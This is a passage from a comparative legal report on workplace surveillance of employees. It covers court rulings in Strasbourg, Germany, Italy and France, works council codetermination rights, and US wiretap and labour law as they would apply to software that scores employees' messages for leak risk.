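| Extent | Content of all messages on the account, recorded for nine days | Ten days of filming at the tills, in a place open to the public |
| Reasons | General risks, with no sign that they had materialised | Large losses and a reasonable suspicion of theft |
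| Alternatives | National courts did not examine them sufficiently | National courts found none; a warning could have defeated the purpose |
| Consequences | Dismissal, which the national courts did not weigh | Dismissal, with footage used only to trace and discipline those responsible |
| Safeguards | None that prevented unannounced reading of content | Remedies before the data protection agency and the civil courts |

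The Spanish employer knew that goods had disappeared, and the cameras covered the place where thieves had probably taken them. The court accepted that a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, combined with losses on this scale, could justify hidden cameras, especially because several employees seemed to be acting together. It refused to accept "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing as sufficient, and Wolters Kluwer's *Video surveillance at work* notes that a suspicion of theft does not give employers a "carte blanche".

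The employer did not have to suspect a particular person. The cameras filmed every cashier all day, including any who had done nothing wrong. An employer that knows of a loss but not who caused it may therefore search for the culprit, provided it can limit the search to a particular place and a short period. This protects employees less than a rule requiring individual suspicion would, but the search would have been almost pointless if the manager had needed to identify the thieves before looking for them.

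The judges also took the place into account. They considered that workers can expect a great deal of privacy in toilets and changing rooms, a high degree in closed offices, and much less in front of customers. Staff writing to each other have a stronger claim to privacy than cashiers at a till, and Article 8 explicitly covers correspondence.

The difference arose partly because the Spanish courts had examined whether the cameras were suitable, necessary and proportionate, while the Romanian courts had mostly asserted that the employer was entitled to monitor. The European Court of Human Rights criticised the Spanish courts for treating the missing notice as irrelevant, and held that only an overriding public or private interest can excuse a lack of notice, but it let the result stand. An employer's chances in Strasbourg therefore depend partly on how carefully the national courts justified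 ruling in its favour.

### The German rule on keyloggers

German law comes closer to making suspicion a precondition. Schreiner (2018), in *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*, describes the case of a web developer whose employer banned private internet use. In April 2015, the firm emailed its staff that it would log and save all internet traffic, and asked anyone who disagreed to object, but nobody did. The firm then installed a keylogger on the developer's computer, which recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots.

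The developer admitted to spending at most three hours on a computer game over several months and ten minutes a day on emails for his father's firm, all in breaks or other free time. The keylogger data indicated much more private activity, and his employer dismissed him. He won in every court, ending with the Federal Labour Court's ruling of 27 July 2017 (2 AZR 681/16).

That court first rejected the argument that the staff had consented, because silence is not consent and the email had played down what the firm would record. It then considered section 32 of the data protection act in force at the time. One clause allowed processing that was necessary for the employment relationship. Another allowed processing to uncover crimes if the employer had documented facts that gave rise to a suspicion. The firm had no suspicion of a crime, so it had to rely on the first clause.

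The judges compared the keylogger to constant video surveillance. They held that such a severe intrusion could be necessary only if facts already pointed to a crime or another serious breach of duty by the employee. The firm had no such facts. According to *Bundesarbeitsgericht Mit Daten aus illegaler Spähsoftware lässt sich kein Kündigungsgrund beweisen* (2017), a statement by Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority (LfDI), the surveillance was disproportionate because the firm had acted "ins Blaue hinein", roughly "on the off chance". The firm may well have been right about the developer, but what the keylogger found could not justify the surveillance after the fact.

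The suspicion need not be especially strong. In *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2016), a case about a hidden camera in a parts store, the Bundesarbeitsgericht required only a "simple" suspicion, one that goes beyond vague indications and conjecture. The misconduct need not be criminal either. In *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), a case about surveillance by a detective decided a month before the keylogger case, the court held that covert surveillance can be lawful where facts support a concrete suspicion of a serious breach of duty.

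Lighter monitoring does not require suspicion. Schreiner, a lawyer at a German firm, reports that the court thought the employer could have stored the developer's browser history without suspecting him of misconduct, because the history would have shown which sites he visited but not what he typed there. Schreiner concludes that employers should rely on random checks or on a specific, documented suspicion, and should describe any monitoring in advance in the employment contract or a collective agreement.

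Section 26 of the new data protection act has contained both clauses since 2018. The EU Court's Hesse judgment undermined the clause on necessity because that clause merely repeated the GDPR. This objection is weaker against the clause on crimes, which adds a condition that the GDPR lacks. If courts could no longer apply the clause on crimes either, a German court could still reach much the same result by weighing the employer's legitimate interest against the severity of the intrusion.

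None of these employers scored workers continuously. The German ruling closest to continuous scoring is the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), about a works agreement on "workload statistics" that provided for software to record, store and evaluate individual steps of employees' work throughout their working time. Although the purpose was not to find misconduct, the court held that this seriously intruded on employees' personality rights and that the employer's interests did not justify it. The ruling does not ban all continuous measurement, since the Hanover court accepted Amazon's scanners six years later. Amazon needed current data to route goods, and a firm that scores messages would have no comparable operational need.

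### Defensive controls in Italy

Italy has restricted remote monitoring of workers since 1970, originally with criminal penalties. In Schreiner's case report, the Italian lawyer Caterina Rucci recalls a program called Super Scout, which resembled the German keylogger. In 2005, the Court of Appeal of Milan held that the program was unlawful and that the employer could not use its data to justify a dismissal. A 2015 reform relaxed the rules for tools employees use to do their work, but Rucci thinks continuous remote monitoring of the websites employees visit would still be unlawful.

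Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute allows an employer to use equipment capable of monitoring workers only if it has an organisational, safety or security reason and either reaches an agreement with staff representatives or obtains official authorisation. Judges developed an exception, known as "defensive controls", for employers investigating wrongdoing. Without some limit, this exception would have covered almost all monitoring, because almost any monitoring can serve to detect wrongdoing.

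The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, set that limit in September 2021 (ruling no. 25732). The employer had examined an employee's computer after a virus spread through its network. The court held that general measures to protect company property remain subject to Article 4 even when they also detect misconduct. It held that checks on particular employees fall outside Article 4 only if the employer has a well-founded suspicion of an unlawful act and examines data gathered after that suspicion arose.

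The timing condition makes the Italian exception stricter than the German rule. A German employer with a documented suspicion may be able to consult logs it has lawfully kept, but an Italian employer relying on defensive controls cannot search older data to confirm a suspicion. It must start collecting data after it has a reason to suspect the worker, as the Spanish manager did. To use older data, it must have followed the Article 4 procedure, where that applies, told workers how it may monitor them, and complied with data protection law.

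### Whether a score can supply the suspicion

Continuous risk scoring seems to reverse the order these courts require. The Spanish manager had a loss, then a suspicion, then a search, whereas scoring software searches everyone's messages to produce a suspicion. If an employer needs a suspicion before it may read messages, the score cannot provide it, because the software has already read them. The keylogger ruling supports this argument, since the court did not count evidence from the search as a reason for starting it.

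Taken literally, though, the argument would also rule out checks that no court has objected to, including those that first give an employer grounds for suspicion. The Spanish manager suspected no one when he compared stock with sales and discovered the thefts. The German judges would have allowed checks of stored browser histories. These checks reveal much less about individuals than the text of their messages does. The argument is therefore a strong objection to scoring everyone's messages but a weak one to logging who copies confidential files.

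A firm might accept that most flagged workers are not leakers and use an alert only to justify the next step, such as reading a flagged worker's messages. In the hypothetical firm of 10,000 employees, roughly one in twelve flagged workers would be a leaker, which might be enough to justify looking at them more closely. A "simple" suspicion can turn out to be wrong, and the cameras in Spain also filmed people who had stolen nothing.

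The more serious difficulty is that German law requires facts, while the score behind the alert mixes facts about one worker with assumptions drawn from others. The demoted employee did copy a folder to her personal cloud account, but the claim that demoted people who write angry messages are more likely to leak data is a generalisation, even if it is true. To rely on the alert, the firm would have to point to the copying, so the score would add little. Without the copying, a German court would probably see only conjecture.

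Predicting misconduct creates a further problem. The European Court of Human Rights referred to a reasonable suspicion that someone "has been" guilty of serious misconduct, and the German clause on crimes concerns uncovering offences, not forecasting them. In the supermarket case, the goods were already missing. A high score may mean only that a worker could leak something next month, in which case the firm has no act to suspect her of.

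### Security duties and hidden names

Employers have a substantial argument for searching without suspicion. Article 32 of the GDPR requires them to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised disclosure, and an insider can cause a breach as easily as a hacker. Someone who steals a customer list also leaves the original in place, so a stock count won't reveal the loss as it could with stolen groceries, and the firm might never have reason to suspect anyone.

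Some laws even require checks without suspicion. EU securities rules require investment firms to record conversations about client orders and to monitor the records periodically. According to Eurofound, Denmark lets companies use cameras at work for security and crime prevention but not to monitor efficiency. An employer can fairly conclude that prevention is a legitimate aim and that some monitoring has to come before any suspicion.

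A legal duty to guard against misconduct does not let an employer use any method it chooses. The GDPR contains both the Article 32 duty and the limits on data collection, and a firm can often meet that duty by restricting access to files or logging transfers. The securities rules cover specified conversations in one industry, so they offer little support to a manufacturer that wants to score the mood of its whole staff. The judgment in *Bărbulescu* shows how the European Court of Human Rights may respond when an employer cites trade secrets without any sign of a threat to them.

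Employers can also divide the monitoring into stages. The software first analyses events under pseudonyms. When a pattern crosses a threshold, an analyst sees the events without a name. A second person, such as the data protection officer, then decides whether the facts justify revealing the name. Nobody may read the messages before that decision. Microsoft's products hide names by default, but the employer decides who may reveal them.

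This design would help under several of the Strasbourg factors. Fewer people see the results, nobody reads content at first, and a court can review the second person's written decision. It works poorly if the analyst can see the messages, because their content often identifies the writer. The data also remain personal data under the GDPR as long as the firm can link them back to names.

The unresolved issue is whether scanning people's messages with software intrudes on them if no human ever sees the messages. In a related case about the police, Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2018 that automatic number-plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver they cover, even when the system finds no match and deletes the data at once. A labour court weighing a private employer's interests need not go as far. But scoring software usually retains data to establish what is normal for each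 worker, which makes it harder to argue that workers who trigger no alert are unaffected.

The rulings in Strasbourg, Germany and Italy described here did not involve a risk score or a pseudonymous alert, so we can only infer how they apply to either. A staged system is most likely to be upheld if an event such as the copying of the folder triggers the alert. In Germany, the firm could document that event and use it to justify a closer look at the demoted employee. In Italy, if the firm relied on defensive controls, it could examine only data gathered after it learned of the copying, which would exclude the angry message if she had sent it earlier that week.

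## Works councils and unions: consent, consultation and information

An employer that hides workers' names from its analysts can usually also decide when to reveal them. In Germany, a works council can stop the employer from deciding this alone by insisting on a binding agreement, and the employer may not run the software until there is one. This right of codetermination means the employer needs the works council's agreement before monitoring starts, whereas under the GDPR it can usually start once it has decided for itself that the monitoring is justified. Elsewhere in Europe, the rights of staff representatives range from a stronger veto than the German one to a right only to be informed.

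### What counts as monitoring in German law

The German right comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act of 1972. It applies when an employer wants to introduce or use "technical devices designed to monitor" how employees behave or perform (English version from the Federal Ministry of Justice).

In Germany, a device falls under section 87 if it can collect or record information about an employee's behaviour or performance, whatever the employer intends. The key word in the statute, "bestimmt", can mean "intended", but courts have read it as "objectively suitable" since the 1970s, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024) restates the rule. An email system can therefore be covered even if the employer bought it to send email and nobody designed it to monitor anyone.

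The judges based this reading on the harm the right is meant to prevent. Workers often cannot detect or avoid technical monitoring, which can make them more dependent on the employer and less free in how they behave. A worker who knows a program logs her activity may feel this pressure even if her manager never opens the log.

The rule applies only if the device itself carries out at least part of the monitoring by collecting, storing or processing data automatically. In 2013, the Federal Labour Court found no codetermination right where an employer had used Google Maps to check the distance in an employee's travel claim, because a person did the checking. The data must also normally relate to identifiable employees. Figures for a whole group count only if the pressure on the group reaches each member, as the court once held for six to eight people on group piecework.

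Trivial or familiar software is not exempt. In 2018 the same court refused to exempt an Excel spreadsheet that recorded attendance. The industry association Bitkom considers the council's right too broad. Its *Stellungnahme zur Mitbestimmung* (2023), a submission to a parliamentary committee, proposed limiting the right to cases where the employer actually uses data to monitor behaviour or performance. The objection has some merit, because almost every program now logs who did what and when. A council that has to negotiate over spreadsheets also has less time for the few systems that could do real harm.

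However, Bitkom's proposal would make the right hard to use when it matters most. A council can find out what software can do before the employer installs it, but it can find out how managers use the data only afterwards, if at all. That use can also change years later.

### From a plan to a binding agreement

Under section 90 of the Act, the employer must inform the works council in good time about planned technical systems and working procedures, and supply the necessary documents. It must also discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. The Works Councils Modernisation Act of 2021 amended section 90 to state explicitly that it covers plans to use AI.

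The amendment also made it easier for councils to get expert help. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, and the employer, which pays, can dispute this. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides must still agree on details such as who the expert will be and what the work will cost, so a reluctant employer can delay the process. The Act does not define AI, so an employer might argue that a scoring tool built on fixed rules does not qualify. This would affect only the right to an expert, because section 87 also covers simple software.

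Successful negotiations produce a works agreement, which applies directly to the employees it covers. Employees cannot waive their rights under it without the works council's consent. Either side can normally terminate the agreement with three months' notice, but its rules on matters such as monitoring continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them.

### When the negotiations fail

Either side can take a deadlock to a conciliation committee. The employer and the works council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an independent chair. If they cannot agree, the labour court appoints one. The committee decides by majority. The chair abstains from the first vote, then takes part in a second if the first is tied. If one side refuses to appoint members, or its members stay away, the others can decide without them.

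The committee's award replaces the missing agreement, and the employer pays the costs of the proceedings. The award must take reasonable account of both the firm's and the employees' interests. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in the labour court on the ground that the committee exceeded its discretion. Courts do overturn awards, as the Federal Labour Court did in 2017 when it rejected the workload statistics introduced under one.

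A German works council cannot permanently veto monitoring software. An employer that convinces the chair of the conciliation committee can introduce the software over the council's objections, though perhaps with conditions it did not want. Much of the council's bargaining power comes from the delay and expense of a dispute. A contested system may stand idle for months while the employer pays for licences, lawyers and the committee, so the employer may prefer to accept a few restrictions on access.

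Since a 1994 decision of the Federal Labour Court, a works council has been able to ask a labour court for an injunction against a measure that the employer introduces without agreement, including an interim order in urgent cases. An employer that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to €10,000 for each breach. The maximum fines under the GDPR are much higher, but the council doesn't have to prove that the monitoring is disproportionate. It only has to show that section 87 covers the system, that it holds the right itself, and that there is no agreement or award.

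### Headsets in a clothing shop

The 2024 ruling on headsets applied the test to a system that recorded almost nothing. A clothing retailer wanted to use about 34 headsets in a branch with more than 200 employees. Everyone wearing one joined a single live conversation. Managers and supervisors had to wear them, and so did one person each at the tills, in the fitting rooms and in the team that tidied up and handled returns. The system could not record speech. The branch's works council asked for an injunction, and the lower courts refused it.

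The Bundesarbeitsgericht considered two ways the headsets might monitor staff. IT staff at the group's Dublin headquarters could see in an online portal when each device connected. The court did not count this as monitoring, because employees took a headset at random from a common pool every day and nobody recorded who had which. A supervisor could in theory watch someone pick up a headset and learn its identification number, but the court did not consider a theoretical possibility sufficient.

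The live conversation did count, because supervisors could listen at any time to everyone on the shift who wore a headset, and could recognise speakers from their voices, the subject, the rota or the use of names. Employees could not avoid this by taking the headset off or turning the volume down, since their silence might suggest that they were not working. The court held that this put them under constant pressure, even though the system did not record what they said.

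The local works council still lost because the court found that the right belonged to the central works council. German companies with several works councils also have a central one, made up of their delegates. It is responsible for matters that affect more than one workplace and that the local councils cannot settle themselves. The retailer used the headsets in all its German branches, IT staff in Dublin maintained them centrally, and the branch had no IT department. The court found that these facts required uniform rules. The central works council had already reached an agreement on the headsets in 2021.

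An employer's wish for uniform rules or lower costs is not enough to move the right from local councils to a higher-level one. But firms increasingly rent software that one team administers for the whole company, and that will often be enough. The representatives who negotiate may then never have worked in the office or shop where the software causes trouble. However, they can set limits for every branch at once, and local councils do not each have to learn how the software works.

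### ChatGPT through private accounts

Six months earlier, the Hamburg labour court had ruled that a case fell outside section 87. Littler's *Does Works Council Have Say When Employees Use ChatGPT* describes an employer that published guidelines on its intranet allowing staff to use generative AI at work. Employees used the tools through a web browser and had to set up and pay for their own private accounts. The works council for the whole corporate group sought an interim injunction to stop this.

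The court refused on 16 January 2024 (case 24 BVGa 1/24). According to the HR association SHRM, it held that the guidelines concerned how employees do their work, which is outside codetermination, and that private ChatGPT accounts were not a device for monitoring them. The law firm SKW Schwarz considers it decisive that the employer had installed nothing on its own systems. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, might hold a detailed record of an employee's prompts, but the employer could not read it.

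Employees had to label work they had produced with AI, which gave managers some information about them. But section 87 covers monitoring only when a device does at least part of it, and the employees reported this information themselves.

The decision has limited reach because it came from a first-instance court in urgent proceedings and concerned private ChatGPT accounts, which companies with confidential data have good reasons to avoid. If the same employer bought business accounts that let administrators see who used the tool and when, section 87 would almost certainly apply. Microsoft's message scanner already covers prompts to Copilot, so a company that moved its staff from private ChatGPT accounts to Copilot could also acquire a system for monitoring them.

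### What councils obtain

Councils seldom try to keep software out altogether. They usually accept it in exchange for limits on what the employer may do with the data. The headset retailer's arrangement is common in large firms: a framework agreement sets general rules for IT, and an annex covers each new system. A typical agreement contains some or all of the following:

- a closed list of purposes and of the data the system may use;
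- a list of permitted reports, with individual rankings switched off or restricted;
- the roles that may see the data, and a log of who has looked at them;
- periods after which the employer must delete the data;
- a procedure for examining one person's data, often with a works council member present;
- a duty to return to the council before activating new functions;
- a promise not to discipline anyone on the basis of data that the employer obtained in breach of the agreement.

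An agreement with a works council or union can be more precise than the GDPR's principles. The GDPR requires employers to keep personal data no longer than necessary, for example, while an agreement can set a limit in days, such as 31 or 90. The agreement must still comply with the GDPR, as the CJEU held in *K GmbH*, so the two sides cannot agree to unnecessary monitoring.

A list of permitted functions also goes out of date when a vendor adds new ones every month. *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, published by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the German trade unions, proposes that councils supplement their usual procedures with codetermination plans, checklists and a moderated dialogue about a system's specification. This would involve councils while the employer can still change the design, but it would also require a good deal of work from people who may have little technical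 training.

### Consent in Austria, the Netherlands and Italy

Austria gives works councils a stronger veto over the most intrusive monitoring systems than Germany does. An employer needs the council's consent for technical monitoring that affects human dignity, and no committee or court can replace that consent. For other systems that process employees' data beyond routine administration, a conciliation board can overrule the council's refusal. In workplaces without a council, monitoring that affects dignity requires each employee's consent, which is a poor substitute because employees face pressure to agree.

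Dutch law requires a works council's consent for systems intended or suitable for monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance. The statute itself contains the test that German judges had to develop. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a local court for permission, which the court grants if the refusal was unreasonable or if weighty business reasons require the decision. If the employer goes ahead without consent, the council has a month to declare the decision void.

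Italy has no works councils of the German kind, so union representatives in the workplace negotiate the agreement under Article 4. If they refuse, the labour inspectorate can authorise the equipment and attach conditions. The procedure does not apply to tools that employees use to do their work or to systems that register attendance. The scope of this exception is open to argument, because an email account is a work tool, but a program that scans the account to score the employee does not help her do her work.

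| Country | What representatives can do | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Refuse consent to monitoring that affects dignity | Nobody |
| Germany | Refuse agreement to any device capable of monitoring | Conciliation committee |
| Netherlands | Refuse consent to systems suitable for monitoring | Local court |
| Italy | Refuse an agreement under Article 4 | Labour inspectorate |
| France | Give an opinion, with an expert's help | The employer may disregard the opinion |
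| Spain | Give an opinion and learn how algorithms work | The employer may disregard the opinion |

### Consultation in France

Directive 2002/14/EC gives employee representatives across the EU, in all but small firms, a minimum right to be informed and consulted about substantial changes to work organisation. Eurofound considers the introduction of devices to monitor behaviour or performance to be such a change, although national laws rarely make this explicit. Practice varies widely. Slovenia's 2023 data protection law, for example, expressly requires consultation before video surveillance, while Ireland gives representatives no significant role in data processing at work.

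In France, the employer must consult the social and economic committee, the elected staff body, before it introduces new technology or means of monitoring employees. In firms with at least 50 employees, the committee can appoint an expert, mostly at the employer's expense. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it uses an expert. If it gives none in that time, its opinion is legally considered negative, but the employer may still proceed.

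The committee can still enforce the timing of its consultation. On 14 February 2025, a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's use of several AI tools until the consultation was complete. The company had begun piloting the tools before its committee had given an opinion, and regarded the pilot as an experiment. The judge held that the pilot was a first stage of implementation because employees were already using the tools.

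The order matters because companies usually introduce software in stages. A company may test a system with one team, extend the test and consult the committee only once half the staff already use it. If a pilot counts as implementation, the employer must consult the committee before the test begins. But the suspension lasts only until the consultation ends, and a French employer can then install the system as planned.

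Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers who learn about a system shortly before installation have no real influence over it. By then, the employer has signed the contract and often configured the software. Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover the design of these systems and the decision to introduce them. Consultation can still bring out facts that later help a regulator or a court, but only if the workers' representatives know what to ask.

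### Information about algorithms in Spain and Italy

Spain and Italy have tried to make sure that workers' representatives are informed about automated systems. A 2021 Spanish law entitles works councils to learn the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect decisions on working conditions or on who gets and keeps a job. Although the law became known for its rules on delivery riders, this right applies in every sector. Spanish works councils can also give an opinion before an employer introduces systems for controlling work, but they cannot block those systems.

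Italy added a similar duty in 2022, covering automated decisions and automated monitoring. Employers must inform each worker and the workplace's union representatives, or the unions' local branches if there are no representatives. Courts in Palermo and Turin enforced the duty in 2023 against Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo. Both courts treated the company's failure to inform unions adequately as anti-union conduct, for which Italian law has a fast procedure, and ordered it to disclose how its systems worked. The unions could therefore sue in their own right, without finding a rider willing to challenge the platform.

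In May 2023 the Italian legislature narrowed the duty to "fully automated" systems and added protection for trade secrets. An employer that has a supervisor approve each recommendation can now argue that the duty does not apply. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) still counts both countries among those that have gone beyond the GDPR, because representatives as well as individual workers receive the information. Representatives can use the information in negotiations, but the employer does not have to change anything as a result.

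The United States has no works councils, and workers' influence depends on unions. A unionised employer must bargain over working conditions, and the federal National Labor Relations Board held in 1997 that these include the use of hidden cameras. Some collective agreements now contain clauses on automated management and surveillance. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) examines these clauses through a survey of unionised workers. However, only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union.

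### How much representatives achieve

Even German codetermination protects only workers who have a works council. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains that employees in firms with at least five staff may elect one but do not have to. Around 45% of German workers have a works council, according to Gaudio and Nogarede. Section 87 has no effect for the rest, so their employers can install the same software without asking anyone.

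Where councils exist, employers sometimes ignore them. The French research behind Gaudio and Nogarede's study found that the telecoms company Orange had not consulted its staff representatives while working on a tool that records and analyses customer-service calls in real time, although French law clearly provides for such consultation. Gaudio and Nogarede call this evidence anecdotal, and one company's case cannot show how common the practice is.

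Gaudio and Nogarede also draw on two earlier studies of councils that had rights but made little use of them. Wolfie Christl's 2021 study covered monitoring software in Austrian companies, where representatives have some of the strongest rights in Europe. A 2020 study by Philipp Staab and Sascha-Christopher Geschke examined Zonar, a system in which employees of the German online retailer Zalando rated each other's work. Gaudio and Nogarede take both studies to suggest that councils may be unable or unwilling to prevent intrusive systems. A council without technical knowledge needs an expert and time, but neither will help if its members think the software is good for the firm or prefer to use their influence on pay.

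In *Contested Transparency*, Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) studied more than 21,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use digital monitoring. A comparison of firms just above and below the size at which representation rights begin suggested the same. They argue that workers resist monitoring less if somebody can stop the employer from using it to punish them. The data record only whether firms use the technology, so they cannot show whether councils made it less intrusive.

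The most encouraging evidence comes from *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a 2025 working paper by Milanez for the OECD. The paper reports a laboratory experiment in which workers from three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system. Changing the system's settings could affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design the system, and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

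Aloisi and De Stefano cite this as evidence that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality", which overstates the result. The participants judged that the design would do both, but no firm put it into operation. The sample was also small, with three firms in one sector, and Milanez calls for larger studies in other sectors and countries. All three firms had works councils, so their managers already had reason to take staff objections seriously. The experiment shows that agreement is possible when everyone tries to reach it, but not how often employers would try without a legal duty.

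Employers may also overstate how much they consult workers. In an OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, but *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body, points out that the firms mostly meant managers.

Codetermination can also miss a kind of harm that has little to do with surveillance. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2025), in *Between control and participation*, studied an algorithmic management system at a German logistics firm. Managers did not set out to monitor people more closely, but the system centralised knowledge about the work and left workers with less power. A council that had negotiated excellent rules on data access and deletion might not have prevented this, because such rules restrict what managers learn about workers without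 preserving workers' own knowledge of the job.

### Plans for new laws

Germany has tried since the 1980s to pass a separate law on employee data. The latest attempt covered by Hogan Lovells' *AI and data privacy* is a draft Employee Data Act from October 2024. It would have clarified what works agreements on data protection must contain and given works councils codetermination over appointing and dismissing data protection officers. The governing coalition collapsed the following month, before parliament could vote on the draft, and it never became law. Works councils' power over monitoring therefore still rests on one line of a 1972 statute, as the courts have interpreted it.

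The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that the responsible commissioner hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December. The member states and the European Parliament would then have to negotiate it. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) argues that German works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI but will need standards that apply beyond the individual firm. Such standards would also cover workplaces without a council.

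### The message-scoring example

In Germany, codetermination would plainly cover the message-scoring example, because the software collects data automatically and produces a score for each employee. Hiding the names behind pseudonyms would not change this, because a firm that can reveal the names can still identify the employees, whereas nobody could connect the headset data with particular people. The firm could not rely on the Hamburg decision either, because the scanner would run on the firm's own systems and the firm's analysts would read the results.

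Section 87 applies even if the firm already owns the software and needs only to switch the scoring on, because it covers the use of a device as well as its introduction. The firm therefore should not start with Microsoft's analytics mode to see whether scoring would be worthwhile, since even a trial evaluates what employees have done. If one IT team runs the system for several sites, the central works council would probably be the one to negotiate.

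The works council would be in a strong position. It could call in an expert, whom the law considers necessary if the classifiers use AI, and ask how often the software flags innocent people. If the firm could not answer, the committee's neutral chair would have little reason to approve the full system. The committee would more likely settle on something like the staged design: alerts based on file transfers, no scanning of messages for tone, deletion after a fixed period, and a works council member present when the firm reveals a name. The firm would have to return to the council before turning on the message scanner later.

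Under such an agreement, the demoted employee's complaint about her manager would not affect any score. Copying the folder would still produce an alert, and the firm could ask her about it. Before dismissing her, the firm would have to give the works council its reasons under section 102 of the Act, or the dismissal would be void. The council could object, but it could not normally prevent the dismissal.

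The same firm would face different obstacles elsewhere. An Austrian works council could argue that scoring the mood of private messages affects human dignity, and if that argument succeeded, the council's refusal would be final. A French committee could delay the system for a month or two and publicise an expert's criticism. In Spain, the firm might deny that a security score affects working conditions and so refuse to explain it. That position would be hard to maintain once an employee had lost her job because of an alert. A German firm whose employees had never elected a works council could start scoring immediately, subject only to the GDPR.

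## Notice laws and private lawsuits in the United States

An American firm whose workers have no union can usually start scoring their messages once it has told them that it may monitor its systems. No federal statute requires the firm to show that the scoring is necessary, and few state statutes do. American workers can sometimes sue for a fixed sum without proving any loss, a right the GDPR does not offer, but this right has mattered most in Illinois, under a statute that covers only biometric data such as fingerprints.

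### The federal wiretap law and its exceptions

The main federal statute on monitoring is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The two parts that matter to employers are the Wiretap Act, which forbids using a device to intercept the contents of a communication, and the Stored Communications Act, which protects stored messages.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012), illegal interception can bring five years in prison and, for an organisation, a fine of up to $500,000. A victim can also sue for the greatest of actual losses, $100 a day or $10,000, plus lawyers' fees and possibly punitive damages. Most federal courts think they may award no damages at all, but the sums available are far larger than the €200 that a German employee won when his employer moved his data to Workday.

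Employers avoid these penalties mainly through the exception for consent. Federal law requires only one party's consent, so an employee who agrees to monitoring also lets her employer monitor the messages other people send her. Consent can be implied, for instance when someone uses a telephone after hearing that the line is recorded. It must be voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a choice between "unpalatable alternatives" can still count. European regulators would reject consent from a worker who signs because she needs the job. Some states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

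Another exception covers equipment used in the ordinary course of business. Courts look for a legitimate business reason and routine monitoring, and some also require notice to employees. The exception refers to telephone and telegraph equipment, so it applies more readily to call-centre phones than to a program that scans chats. DBL's *Workplace Monitoring Laws* (2026), a law-firm guide, advises employers to have staff sign a policy, which serves as the legal basis for monitoring company systems.

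Employers face even fewer restrictions on reading stored messages than on intercepting them. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, known as the Stored Communications Act, exempts access authorised by the provider of the communications service, so a firm that runs its own mail system can authorise its own access to messages stored there. It cannot do this for a worker's private webmail, and DBL identifies access to personal accounts as the main employer activity the Act restricts. Courts disagree about when an interception occurs, so a scanner that reads copies of messages after delivery may fall under the more permissive rules for stored messages.

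The Wiretap Act also protects only the "contents" of a communication, meaning its substance. It does not cover a log showing that someone copied a folder, swiped a badge or stopped typing for ten minutes. Once an employer has valid consent to read messages, neither part of the statute limits what the employer's software may infer from them.

### Surveillance of organising

Labour law restricts what an employer may look for. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who organise a union or act together over pay and conditions, even in workplaces without a union. An employer breaks the law if it introduces monitoring in response to such activity, uses existing tools to discover it, or gives workers the impression that it is monitoring that activity.

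Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel and chief prosecutor of the National Labor Relations Board, collected the precedents in a memo to her regional offices, *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022). She cited a food company that reviewed break-room footage to watch employees distribute union literature. She also argued that an employer could break the law by using an algorithm that disciplines people for protected activity, and that the software's vendor might be liable too. Employers whose workers have a union must bargain over tracking technology and how they use the data.

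The memo also proposed a new test, under which the Board would presume a violation if an employer's monitoring and management practices together tended to keep a reasonable employee from organising. An employer with a strong enough business need could continue the practices, but it would normally have to tell workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information. The Board would thus have considered the combined effect of many small measurements, which the Conseil d'État seems to have left out when it assessed Amazon's indicators one at a time.

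The memo only set out what Abruzzo would argue before the Board. The NLRB's list of *General Counsel Memos* marks it as rescinded on 14 February 2025. The rescission left the older precedents in place because a general counsel cannot repeal the Board's decisions. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that the Board has had a 3–1 Republican majority since August 2026, which could reconsider some of those precedents.

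The change of general counsel matters because workers cannot sue under this Act. They file a charge, and the general counsel's office decides whether to pursue it. If the office wins, the Board can order reinstatement and back pay but not a fine. According to Vedder Price's *2026 NLRB Enforcement Priorities*, the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, will also leave in place a 2019 decision that lets employers reserve email and IT systems for work, even when employees want to use them for union organising.

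These rules are hard to apply to message scanners, because software that scans every message will also scan those about organising. The demoted employee's complaint that her manager was unfair is probably a personal grievance, which section 7 does not protect. If she had asked her colleague to join her in raising it with management, her message might have been protected. A classifier that detects anger could flag both messages, and a firm that disciplined her over the second would risk a charge even if it had only been looking for leaks.

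### What state laws require

A few states go further than federal law. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require notice of electronic monitoring, Illinois requires written consent for biometric data, and California requires employers to justify monitoring as well as disclose it.

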